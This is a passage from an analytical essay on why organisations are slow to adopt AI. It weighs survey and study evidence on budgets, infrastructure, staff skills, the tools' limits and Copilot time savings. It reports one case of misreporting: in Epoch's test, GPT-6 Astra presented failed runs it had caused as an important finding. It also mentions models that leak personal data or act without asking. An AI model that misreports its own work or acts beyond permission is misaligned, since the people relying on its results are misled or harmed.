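These answers are compatible. An office that cannot pay to clean up its records will name budget as the barrier, but its director may still see no point in a larger AI budget if the extra money would go on licences. Money also cannot settle a disagreement about what AI is for. TechSpot describes another Gartner survey in which 78% of 297 chief human resources officers reported no agreement among their leaders on where AI creates value.

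The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 respondents in 2026. Its report, *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, attributes disappointing AI programmes mainly to companies' inability to access their own data reliably. Companies that met their targets cited data as a barrier slightly more often than those that missed them (44% to 40%). Bain's explanation is that the successful companies were using AI on a larger scale and so ran into more serious data problems. That is plausible, but a four-point gap in a sample of this size could easily be chance.

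Companies that missed their targets were more likely to blame organisational obstacles, including insufficient budget. A shortage of money may have caused their failures, but managers may also prefer to blame a budget that somebody else set. The same doubt applies to DayOne's survey of AI projects in South Africa. Gibson (2026), in *Underfunding a leading cause of AI failures for SA firms*, reports that organisations whose ambitions exceeded their budgets were seven times as likely to say that AI had fallen short. The results are preliminary, and about 170 people each judged both the budget and the outcome, so someone disappointed by a project could well have rated both poorly.

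Companies that sell help with infrastructure, such as Kyndryl and Deloitte, tend to find that infrastructure is the problem. Page reports that Kyndryl surveyed 3,700 senior business leaders in 21 countries, and 64% said their infrastructure needed significant redesign before it could support AI at scale. Average readiness, by Kyndryl's measure, fell by ten points in a year to 23%. Deloitte surveyed 515 leaders of large American companies in December 2025 and suggests in its *AI infrastructure survey* that infrastructure may limit expansion more than ambition does.

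Kyndryl's own figures also show that some organisations adopt AI despite poor infrastructure. Worldwide, 84% of its respondents said they were using AI in their workflows beyond pilot projects, so at least some of them must be among the 64% whose systems need redesign. Infrastructure seems to limit how far organisations can extend their use of AI more than whether they can start using it.

A general lack of money is also hard to reconcile with rising budgets. Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*, reports that 85% of the 1,303 respondents to a Gartner survey planned to spend more on AI, but only 22% had extended AI across several business units or taken what Gartner calls an "AI-first approach". Money for AI tools may be easier to obtain than money for work on old records and access permissions.

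Many leaders lack the information to tell whether their AI budget was too small or badly spent. The technology consultancy Version 1 surveyed 2,001 business leaders in the UK and Ireland, and only 16% consistently tracked and reported the commercial results of their AI projects, according to Business Quarter's *AI investment outpaces measurement of returns* (2026). Version 1 has an interest in finding weaknesses that consultants can fix, but if the figure is even roughly right, many of the answers leaders give about what holds AI back are informed guesses.

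### Remote work as preparation for AI

Hiring records are stronger evidence than opinions. Schubert (2026) uses them in *Organizational Technology Ladders* to ask whether American firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later adopted generative AI faster. To let people work from home, firms often had to put their files online, set up secure access and make their procedures less dependent on people sharing a room, and using AI requires many of the same changes.

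Schubert used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. For each firm, the study compared the share of jobs that allowed remote or hybrid work in 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

A firm that likes new technology might adopt both, so Schubert looked for outside pressure to offer remote work. This pressure was stronger for firms whose own jobs suited home working and that hired in places where many jobs suited it, because rival employers could offer it. The method relies on the combination of these two conditions and controls for each separately.

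When this pressure raised a firm's remote hiring by ten percentage points, the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI rose by about 0.4 points. Between occupations in the same firm, the effect was about 0.7 points. These effects are large, since the average firm mentioned generative AI in only about 0.1% of its advertisements. When Schubert left out technology companies, the effect across firms halved, but the effect within firms barely changed. The pressure did not predict changes in firms' hiring for AI skills or advanced degrees before the pandemic, which makes it less likely that the method just picked out technology-oriented firms.

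Schubert explains the result with a simple model. A firm needs a certain level of digital capability, S_G, to use generative AI. It has already built some capability for earlier technologies, S_0, and perhaps more for remote work, S_R. It can reuse a fraction ω of both:

cost of adopting generative AI = S_G − ω × (S_0 + S_R), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose AI requires 100 units of capability, earlier technologies supplied 20, remote work supplied 40, and half of what each supplied can be reused for AI. A firm that adopted remote work then has to build another 70 units, while a firm that did not has to build 90. Firms with more technical skill can reuse a larger fraction, so the same earlier investment leaves them less to build.

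Schubert also used a language model to classify executives' statements on earnings calls with investors. In 44% of the calls with evidence that the firm had adopted generative AI, executives mentioned that existing data infrastructure had helped. They mentioned cloud infrastructure in 29% and security and compliance systems in 17%. Executives who discussed remote work had described investments in the same areas.

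The study does not separate infrastructure from the other changes that remote work brought. Firms also hired more technical staff and managers, and in 47% of the calls about adopting AI, executives credited earlier experience with machine learning or data analysis, so skills may explain part of the effect. The effect was also more than twice as strong in firms that later required staff to come to the office. Schubert takes this as a sign that some firms turned to AI because remote work had gone badly for them, a motive that has little to do with reusable infrastructure. Job advertisements also show only that a firm intends to use AI, not that the AI works well there.

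### How far a cheap chatbot can go

One objection is that chatbots need almost no money or infrastructure. Microsoft includes a basic one, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge, and it can use web pages and any files the user uploads. If the tools are this easy to obtain, a lack of infrastructure can hardly be what keeps organisations from using them.

The objection is correct about individual use and about some small firms, such as a design studio that mainly writes proposals and has few records to connect. To adopt AI, these firms may need no infrastructure beyond a cheap chatbot and an agreed way of using it.

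It is much weaker for the letter office. If a clerk needs three minutes to find each record, upload it and copy the reply back, ten letters a day take half an hour of extra work. The chatbot can draft a letter about a refund, but it cannot check whether the office has already paid it. Petri describes access to the organisation's own data as part of the paid version of Copilot, but this access helps only if the data are in order.

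However, the objection exposes a limit of the infrastructure view. If money and systems fully explained adoption, organisations with plenty of both should have adopted AI. Large British businesses use AI more often than small ones, but about half of businesses with 250 or more staff did not report using any, not even a chatbot that comes free with their office software.

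## The view that staff know-how is the limit

A large firm with money, working systems and a free chatbot may still not use AI because nobody there knows what to do with it. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 60% of British businesses said in early 2025 that limited AI skills, expertise or knowledge prevented them from adopting AI or had done so in the past. Only 23% named cost. But when the ONS asked about barriers in June 2026, no more than about 18% of businesses in any size group named a lack of expertise.

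### What staff need to know

A clerk in the letter office needs to know how to use the tool, including what to put in a request and which documents to attach. The clerk also has to judge the output, which depends more on knowing the subject than the software. An experienced clerk will notice that a draft applies last year's refund policy, but a new recruit may send it. One very small firm told DSIT's interviewers that anyone who writes a blog post with ChatGPT must know the topic well enough to proofread it. Few of the businesses had a set procedure for such checks, so most relied on whoever had used the tool.

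Somebody also has to see where AI would help, which takes knowledge of both the work and the technology. Clerks may know that half the letters they receive contain the same four questions, and the IT staff may know that a language model can sort letters by topic. Unless the two groups talk to each other, nobody will suggest sorting the post automatically. This is part of what economists call the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a particular organisation's work. A later section examines the problem through experiments.

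The office needs programmers and security specialists to connect the tool to the case records, and it can hire them for a few months. To change the signature rule and the clerks' quotas, it also needs managers who can redesign jobs and win agreement for the changes. Innovate UK's *Unlocking UK Economic Growth through AI* (2026), a white paper from the government's innovation agency, reports that employers are short of technical and behavioural skills for adopting AI, and that many smaller businesses do not know how to start.

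An organisation can easily misjudge which kind of know-how it lacks. Many businesses told DSIT's interviewers that they bought ready-made AI because they lacked the technical knowledge to build their own. A large industrial or farming business in the West Midlands said it did so because it did not know precisely what it wanted from AI. Hiring programmers would not have helped that business until somebody there had worked out what it wanted.

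### Absorptive capacity

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a general account of this problem in their 1990 article *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. Each step requires related knowledge the firm already has. People learn by connecting new ideas to familiar ones, so a programmer picks up a second programming language faster than the first. Similarly, a firm that does its own research makes discoveries and gets better at understanding other people's.

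A firm's absorptive capacity depends on how well its employees pass knowledge to each other, as well as on what each of them knows. If the letter office hires an AI specialist who has never answered a letter, the specialist and the clerks may not understand each other well enough to find a use for the technology. If everyone has the same background, they communicate easily but notice fewer new developments outside the firm. Cohen and Levinthal therefore argued that staff need some knowledge in common and some that differs.

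They also argued that because knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, a firm that ignores a fast-moving field may later be unable to recognise an opportunity in it. The firm then sees no reason to invest in learning and falls further behind. If this applies to AI, the organisations that know least about it will often say they have no use for it, and may not mention skills.

The theory may apply less well to chatbots than to the technologies Cohen and Levinthal had in mind. They tested it on research spending by American manufacturers, which had to absorb scientific and engineering knowledge. A clerk can operate a chatbot in plain English and ask it to suggest uses for itself, but its suggestions will be generic unless the clerk can describe how the office actually handles, say, a disputed refund. The theory can also be stretched to dismiss any manager who sees no use for AI as lacking the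 knowledge to see one, although some managers may know their business well and be right.

### What businesses said in early 2025

DSIT's researchers interviewed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. They asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, and about 9% of the businesses they called took part. Sixteen per cent of businesses used AI, 5% planned to, and 80% did neither (figures are rounded).

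The barriers businesses reported depended on how far they had got with adopting AI. Among those with no plans to adopt it, 81% said they had not identified a use for it and 59% named limited skills. Among those planning to adopt it, the most common barriers were limited skills (68%), a lack of tools or platforms for developing AI models (54%) and unclear regulation (43%). Among adopters, 60% said limited skills had prevented them from adopting AI in the past. Asked what hindered wider use across the organisation, 54% of adopters named skills and 30% the lack of an identified use, while 21% said there was no technical barrier.

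A barrier that many businesses mention may not matter much to them. The researchers therefore asked each business how significant its barriers were, and concluded that ethical concerns were the most significant, since 80% of those who had them rated them so. But only 22% of businesses had such concerns. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of how many businesses faced each barrier in a serious form:

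| Barrier | Named by | Rated significant by those who named it | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

On this calculation, limited skills were a serious barrier for about twice as many businesses as cost was. A lack of knowledge may also partly explain the lack of tools, since some businesses in the follow-up interviews did not know what tools existed.

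The interviews show that businesses can lack different kinds of know-how. The interviewee at a mid-sized shop or distributor in the South West found it hard to picture a real application of AI in a shop. A construction business in London had thought of using AI to record statistical data but had not worked out how.

The interviewee at a large retail or distribution business in Wales almost certainly knew more about AI than anyone else there, but still said "we're just not aware of all the solutions that are available to us". People there did not use the tools because they were not aware of them, and were not comfortable with them because they did not use them. This is close to the trap Cohen and Levinthal described. Other businesses had no time to look into AI because their staff were busy with daily tasks, which is a shortage of staff time as much as of knowledge.

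### What had changed by 2026

For a second wave of the research a year later, interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption had doubled to 32%. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%, and the share that simply had no current plans fell from 29% to 24%.

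A lack of skills was again the most common barrier among businesses that had adopted AI or planned to. Ingham reports that 67% of adopters and 78% of planners named it in 2026, up from 60% and 68% in 2025. The 2026 category was "limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases", whereas in 2025 businesses that had not identified a use for AI could choose a separate answer. The broader category could account for the whole increase, so the figures do not establish that the shortage got worse.

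The businesses in each group had also changed. There were twice as many adopters in 2026, so many of them would have counted as planners or non-adopters in 2025. These later adopters may have started with less knowledge of AI, so the average adopter could report more trouble with skills even if every business had improved.

Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. This is lower than the 81% of businesses without plans to use AI that had not identified a use for it in 2025, but again the two answers mean different things. A manager may see a good use for AI and still doubt that it would pay. In both years, businesses that were trying to use AI most often named skills as a barrier, while those that were not most often questioned its value.

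### Why the official statistics give a lower figure

In June 2026, 41% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. A lack of expertise was among the barriers the others named most often. Businesses with 100 to 249 employees reported it most, at around 18%. Between 7% and 14% of businesses, depending on their size, named cost.

The ONS asked only about barriers in the previous three months, while DSIT asked adopters about barriers at any time in the past. An office that struggled with AI in 2024, then trained its clerks and now uses it without much trouble, would tell DSIT that limited skills had once prevented adoption but tell the ONS that it had met no barriers.

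A second office might never have tried AI because nobody there knows anything about it. It would tell DSIT that limited knowledge was a barrier. On the ONS form, it could answer that it had not attempted to use AI, an answer the ONS excludes from its published results on barriers. The ONS figure for expertise would omit both offices, although both have lacked know-how, and include a third office that was having trouble with AI that month.

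The official figure is therefore a poor guide to what keeps businesses from starting to adopt AI, though it is a better guide to what slows those already trying. "Limited AI skills, expertise or knowledge" is also broader than "lack of expertise". A manager who has never opened a chatbot has limited knowledge, but may think of expertise as something only specialists need.

A single survey can give very different figures for the skills shortage. The News International's *Half of London businesses lack AI-ready workforce skills* (2026) reports a Survation poll of 2,043 business leaders. Half believed their employees had the capabilities they needed, down from 63% a year earlier, but only 15% reported significant skills gaps, up from 4%. The "half" in the headline includes everyone who did not say yes, some of whom may have been unsure or seen only a small gap. Since three-quarters of the businesses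 were already using AI, part of the fall in confidence may come from leaders finding out how much there is to learn.

### How much training businesses provide

Businesses that lack skills might be expected to train their staff, but most have not done much of this. Only 11% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that more than half of their workforce had received AI training. This is less surprising given that about 65% did not report using AI at all. If every business that had trained most of its staff was an adopter, these businesses would make up nearly a third of adopters. The official figures do not distinguish an hour's training in writing prompts from a month spent redesigning a process. A later section covers the effects of employer training.

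Only about 2% of the smallest businesses and 10% of those with 250 or more employees had hired people with AI skills. Training existing staff has an advantage over recruitment, on Cohen and Levinthal's account, because existing staff already know the work and need to learn only about AI.

### Management practices and AI adoption

Knowing how to run an organisation may matter as much as knowing about AI. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, used an official 2023 survey of British firms that scores management practices from 0 to 1. The score averages four parts: how a firm improves its processes, uses performance indicators, monitors targets, and hires, trains and promotes staff. They sorted the firms into ten groups by score and found that AI adoption tended to rise from the worst-managed group to the best. The average adoption rate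 across all firms was 10%.

A plausible reason for the link is that a firm that regularly reviews its work knows which steps are slow, so it knows where to try AI and can tell whether it helped. In the letter office, a manager who records how long each type of letter takes can see that refund enquiries are the place to start, without being an expert in language models.

But Poquiz and Nguyen make no causal claim, and their comparison of the ten groups does not separate management from size. Large firms adopt AI more often and usually have more formal targets and reviews, so size could explain much of the pattern. Adopters and non-adopters also had almost identical productivity. This counts against the idea that adopters were better firms in every respect, but it also means adoption had brought no visible productivity advantage by 2023. The survey mostly describes adoption at the start of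 the chatbot era, and the pattern may have changed as the tools became easier to use.

### Whether a lack of skills is a cause or an excuse

A manager who sees no use for AI has no reason to learn about it, and will truthfully say that the business has limited AI skills. In that case, the lack of skills results from not adopting AI. Among businesses without plans to adopt AI in 2025, 81% named limited skills and 59% named the lack of an identified use, so at least 40% named both. Their answers do not show whether the lack of skills or the lack of an identified use came first.

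Businesses with no plans to adopt AI named limited skills as a barrier about as often as adopters did (59% and 60%), which suggests that skills did not decide who adopted. The two groups differed much more on whether they had identified a use for AI. Among businesses without plans, 81% had not, while no more than 40% of adopters named this as a past barrier. Adopters were relying on memory, and businesses may judge skills by different standards, since what a software company calls limited skills might count as expertise at a building firm. Still, many businesses evidently adopted AI despite feeling short of skills.

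Similarly, in McElheran and colleagues' study of American factories, plants whose managers did not cite a lack of expertise used only slightly more AI than the others.

In June 2026, about 62% of the businesses that reported a lack of expertise to the ONS were training or retraining staff in AI, compared with 26% of those that reported no barriers. This suggests that the answer was not just an excuse, because managers would be unlikely to spend money on a problem they had made up. Training may have made some of them aware of what their staff did not know, but the shortage would still be real.

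Know-how also seems to affect what kind of AI a business can use. In 2025, 18% of businesses that used or planned to use language tools reported significant barriers to implementing them, compared with 32% for AI agents. Very few of DSIT's interviewees could explain how an agent works. Most adopters had considered AI for only about a year before introducing it. A shortage of technical skills may therefore be less of a barrier to starting with a chatbot than to moving on to more complex tools such as agents.

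The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant fell from 51% to 38% in a year, which suggests that many managers who saw no use for AI were missing one. Shops and building firms did much the same work in 2026 as in 2025, so the change must have come mostly from what managers knew or from what the tools could do. The surveys cannot separate these two causes. A direct test would be to show managers how similar businesses use AI, without giving them better tools or more money, and see whether they then adopt it. Several businesses with no plans to use AI told DSIT that they wanted examples from their own industry.

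For some businesses, knowing more about AI would not have changed the decision. One transport company tried AI cameras meant to detect people and moving objects around its trucks. It found them unreliable and did not extend their use.

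## The view that the tools still fall short

On this view, many organisations are like the transport company, whose problem was the tool itself. They have changed little because AI cannot yet do most of their work, and more training, money or reorganisation would make only a modest difference.

### Patel's argument

People often explain the limited use of AI outside programming by saying that new technologies spread slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks it hides the fact that the models lack the necessary abilities.

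Patel's argument starts from how people learn at work. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel does not dispute that, but each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist's other tasks change from day to day. Building a separate training process for every small task would cost more than it saved. A person learns such tasks by trying them and listening to corrections.

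Patel argues that AI models have no robust way to learn on the job. AI companies instead pay for training environments that teach a model in advance to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He takes this spending as a sign that the companies do not expect their models to pick up such skills at work any time soon.

Patel argues that a human-like AI would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could start another copy of a model that had already done the job well. Firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they would adopt human-like AI quickly. Since they have not adopted today's AI quickly, Patel concludes that it is not human-like.

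Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AI with highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. Such immigrants join an economy immediately, and Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do the same. Patel uses AGI to mean roughly AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The comparison suggests that AI's ability matters more than how well organisations prepare for it. An experienced accountant from abroad does not need a firm to redesign its processes first, and can start their own firm if none will hire them.

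Patel also points to AI companies' revenue, which he put about four orders of magnitude below what human-level AI would earn. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. This is weaker evidence, because revenue depends on price as well as ability. If competition cut the price of a model's day of work to a dollar, revenue could stay small even if the work were good.

Even if every premise of this argument is right, it follows only that current AI is not a substitute for an employee. Organisations may still be able to get more from the tools they have. Electric motors could not learn on the job either, yet factory owners gained a great deal by rearranging their machines around them. The less a tool can adapt to existing work, the more an organisation has to change that work to suit it, so the tools' limits may be one reason why reorganisation is necessary.

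### What a new employee has that an AI system lacks

An employee has a legal identity and can sign a contract or hold a professional licence. Former employers provide references, and established rules determine who answers for the employee's mistakes. Organisations have developed these arrangements for people over generations but have barely begun to develop them for AI agents.

An immigrant surgeon who trained abroad may be as good as any local colleague, but usually cannot operate until a regulator recognises the qualification. Byrnes's comparison therefore works best for occupations that need no licence, such as programming. Programming is also the one field that Patel exempts from his claim that AI has brought little value.

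Copying a proven model is also riskier than it sounds. A flaw in a model can affect every letter its copies write, whereas a careless clerk spoils only some of their own letters. A model that did well in one office may not suit the next, and its supplier may replace it with a new version. But lawyers and insurers could probably deal with many of these problems if enough money depended on it, so these problems explain a delay of a few years better than one of several decades.

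### Software built around the model

Programming provides another reply to Patel. A model in a chat window sees only the code pasted into it. A coding agent built on the same model can open the project's files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. Much of what the models lacked was this surrounding software, so an observer who judged them before engineers built good agents might have concluded that they were of little use for programming. The same may be true today of insurance claims or planning applications.

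However, programming is unusually well suited to this because automated tests show an agent many of its mistakes. The letter office has no test that shows whether a reply answered the question, so equally good software might help it less.

### Why adoption is slower where errors are dangerous

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but products spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool sold by the medical records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it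 missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Patel could fairly say that this tool lacked ability. But only testing in hospitals revealed that, and such testing takes time even when a tool is good. Suppose a clerk in the letter office needs ten minutes to check an AI draft, which costs the office £4. Sending drafts unread makes sense only if:

share of drafts with a fault × cost of a faulty letter < £4

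If a wrong letter about parking costs £100 to put right, the office can accept faults in up to 4% of drafts. If a letter that wrongly stops somebody's benefits does £10,000 of harm, the limit is 0.04%, or one draft in 2,500.

The office also needs evidence that the model meets the limit. If staff check n drafts and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the model meets the limit therefore takes 75 faultless drafts for parking and 7,500 for benefits. At sixty letters a day, the test lasts a little over a day for parking and 125 working days for benefits, by which time the supplier may have released a new model. The office could test the model on old letters instead, but staff would still have to spend 1,250 hours checking the benefits drafts.

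Even with a perfect model, the office would need to make the same 7,500 checks, because it could not know in advance that the model was perfect. To this extent, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that better models do not remove the delay.

### Limits in human judgement

People's judgement can also hold back the use of AI. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, propose a "human bottleneck" framework for how firms develop new products. They separate limits that will probably shrink as AI improves from those that come from lasting features of how people think and work together.

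Choosing between ideas is one example. AI makes ideas easy to produce, so the people who select them have more to read. Overloaded reviewers tend to prefer familiar ideas, and they may mistake fluent writing for quality. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which reviewers received AI recommendations to pass or reject submissions. Reviewers who received recommendations without reasons made better decisions than people working alone. When the AI also gave written reasons, reviewers followed its advice more often, particularly its rejections, but became no better at spotting when it was wrong. They also engaged less with the submissions.

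Firms can reduce the work of reviewing submissions by redesigning the process. In data from 153 contests with over 74,000 submissions, a system that combined AI ratings with experts' earlier ratings found every finalist after reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than a ranking by the experts' average score. Most of the improvement came from weighting the experts' ratings differently, and less came from adding the AI ratings.

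The framework concerns innovation, so it explains only part of why organisations adopt AI slowly. Patel could also reply that firms need human reviewers only because AI judgement is not good enough yet. That is plausible for a refund letter, which usually has a correct answer, but less convincing for a new product. Customers often cannot say what they want until they have seen it, and a model that learns from text has little evidence of what they want beyond what they say.

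### How the models of November 2026 do at real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

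Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected or revised everything these models produced if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Only someone who understood the experiment would have noticed the mistake, so the work still required an expert's time.

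Newer models have also fallen short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Yet Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional outputs that match industry standards, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result.

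The test comes from a single research organisation, Epoch, and it is strict. It requires finished work at the first attempt without any questions, which few employers expect of a new hire. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, so the scores leave out something the models can do. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. It adopted the tools for this task soon after they became capable of it, but few organisations know as much about AI.

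Other evidence suggests that the tools' remaining weaknesses are more about judgement than simple mistakes. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and finds that its gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. His definition of AGI covers intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes excludes most actual jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

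Mowshowitz also quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis that matter to any office with confidential records. On alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its users would want, Astra scored 37.6%, up from 9.3% for the previous best model, Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Despite this large improvement, an office could hardly leave a system with that score unsupervised.

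### Whether models now learn on the job

The most outdated premise is that models cannot learn as they work. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Models can also retain more information during long tasks. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. Previous models relied on repeated summaries, which could lose details such as why a correction had failed.

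One commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* expected something close to this, suggesting that an agent with good enough notes might not need any other way to learn on the job, and that thousands of copies could pool their experience to make up for learning more slowly than a person.

AI models still have trouble with work that depends on knowledge specific to one workplace. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten tasks from companies' private code, where each company has its own rules and habits. The leading model, Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8% of the time. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, the model produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

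Patel's premise is therefore too strong for a single long task, where models do learn from what they see. It still seems right for the unwritten knowledge that an employee builds up over months, which neither Real-SWE nor Epoch's test measures directly. A better test would be to keep a model in one job for three months, correct its mistakes as a manager would, and compare its work in the third month with its work in the first.

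### What each side expects as models improve

Patel expected AI companies to make significant progress by 2030 on getting models to learn from experience, and to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but not to automate all knowledge work. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. If he is right, organisations will hand over one task after another as models become good enough at each, much as Epoch did with its charts. Once AI can learn a job as a person does, even organisations that have prepared very little will probably adopt it quickly.

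Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, with the longest delays where errors are dangerous. On their account, the gap between what models can do and what organisations do with them could widen while technical progress is rapid. The human bottleneck framework implies that better models will also leave more work waiting for people to judge.

Patel's version is hard to disprove as it stands. When models reach a level he once thought sufficient and still do not earn trillions, he concludes that work requires more than he had realised, and he defends changing his standard in this way. By that rule, slow adoption always counts as evidence of missing ability. A fair test needs a measure of ability that does not depend on adoption, such as Epoch's. Patel would be wrong if a model met an employee's standard across ordinary office work and most employers still made little use of it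 years later. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if organisations with untidy records and unchanged rules put such a model to work within months.

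## Whether time saved by individuals becomes output

An AI tool that is much less capable than a human employee can still save its user time, but the employer may gain nothing from it. Researchers have looked for the effect of these savings in the working weeks of office staff, in software projects and in company sales.

### Less time on email, as much time in meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large workplace experiments with generative AI, which ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Sixty-six large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random, and the researchers compared how the two groups used Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs over six months. Because the workers were chosen at random, the results do not simply reflect keener workers choosing to use the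 tool. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Workers who received a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, compared with an average of 11.7 hours before the experiment. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week without interruptions from email.

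The 31% may be too high. The calculation attributes the whole saving to workers whom the licence turned into regular users, although occasional users may have saved some time too. It also counts gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as time spent on email, so a worker who deals with messages in one block instead of throughout the day appears to save time even if each message takes just as long. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, measured only the time spent reading messages. On that measure, licence holders saved 12 minutes a week and Copilot users about half an hour. Reading time leaves out writing, so the true saving probably lies between the two sets of figures.

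Time spent in meetings did not change, although workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, for example to summarise what colleagues had said. Workers did not complete more documents either. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. A worker can handle email differently without permission, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive at meetings late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves.

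Two results complicate this explanation. Regular users finished co-edited documents about 25% faster, so some shared work did speed up. And in the earlier analysis, meeting time among workers with Copilot rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at just as many. Some teams may have held shorter meetings while others found meetings more useful and held more of them, and an average near zero would hide both changes.

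The experiment also could not show what happens when a whole team has the tool, because Microsoft limited each firm to 300 licences and the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were much the same for workers with more such colleagues, but even among them only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The firms did not have to redesign any work, so the experiment compared AI alone with no AI. The results support the reorganisation view's claim that AI alone changes little about shared work, at least in the first six months, but they do not show that redesigning the work would have done better.

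Which firm people worked for predicted their use of Copilot better than anything else the researchers measured. At one firm, workers with a licence used it in 75% of weeks on average, and at another in 6.3%. Differences between firms accounted for about 26% of the variation in use among workers, compared with 12% for workers' earlier habits and less than 5% for industry. All the firms were large, had volunteered and received the same tool, so the price of a licence and the quality of the model cannot easily explain the gap. Training and management might explain it, but the researchers had no data on either.

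### From code to finished software

Software development leaves a record of each stage of the work, which makes it easier to see where a gain disappears. Developers save small changes to the code as they work, bundle these into a proposed change for colleagues to check, and eventually publish a release, a finished version that people can use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and collaborate on code. They compared three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which carry out a task alone and submit the result for checking.

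The researchers matched each developer who took up a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have included people who were using AI without leaving a trace. Developers might also take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, so the researchers ran the same test on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who took up Docker were saving 23% more changes several months later. Even if all of that came from busier projects, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

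| Increase after 21 to 30 weeks | Saved changes | Proposed changes | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
| Total | about 180% | about 150% | about 50% | about 30% |

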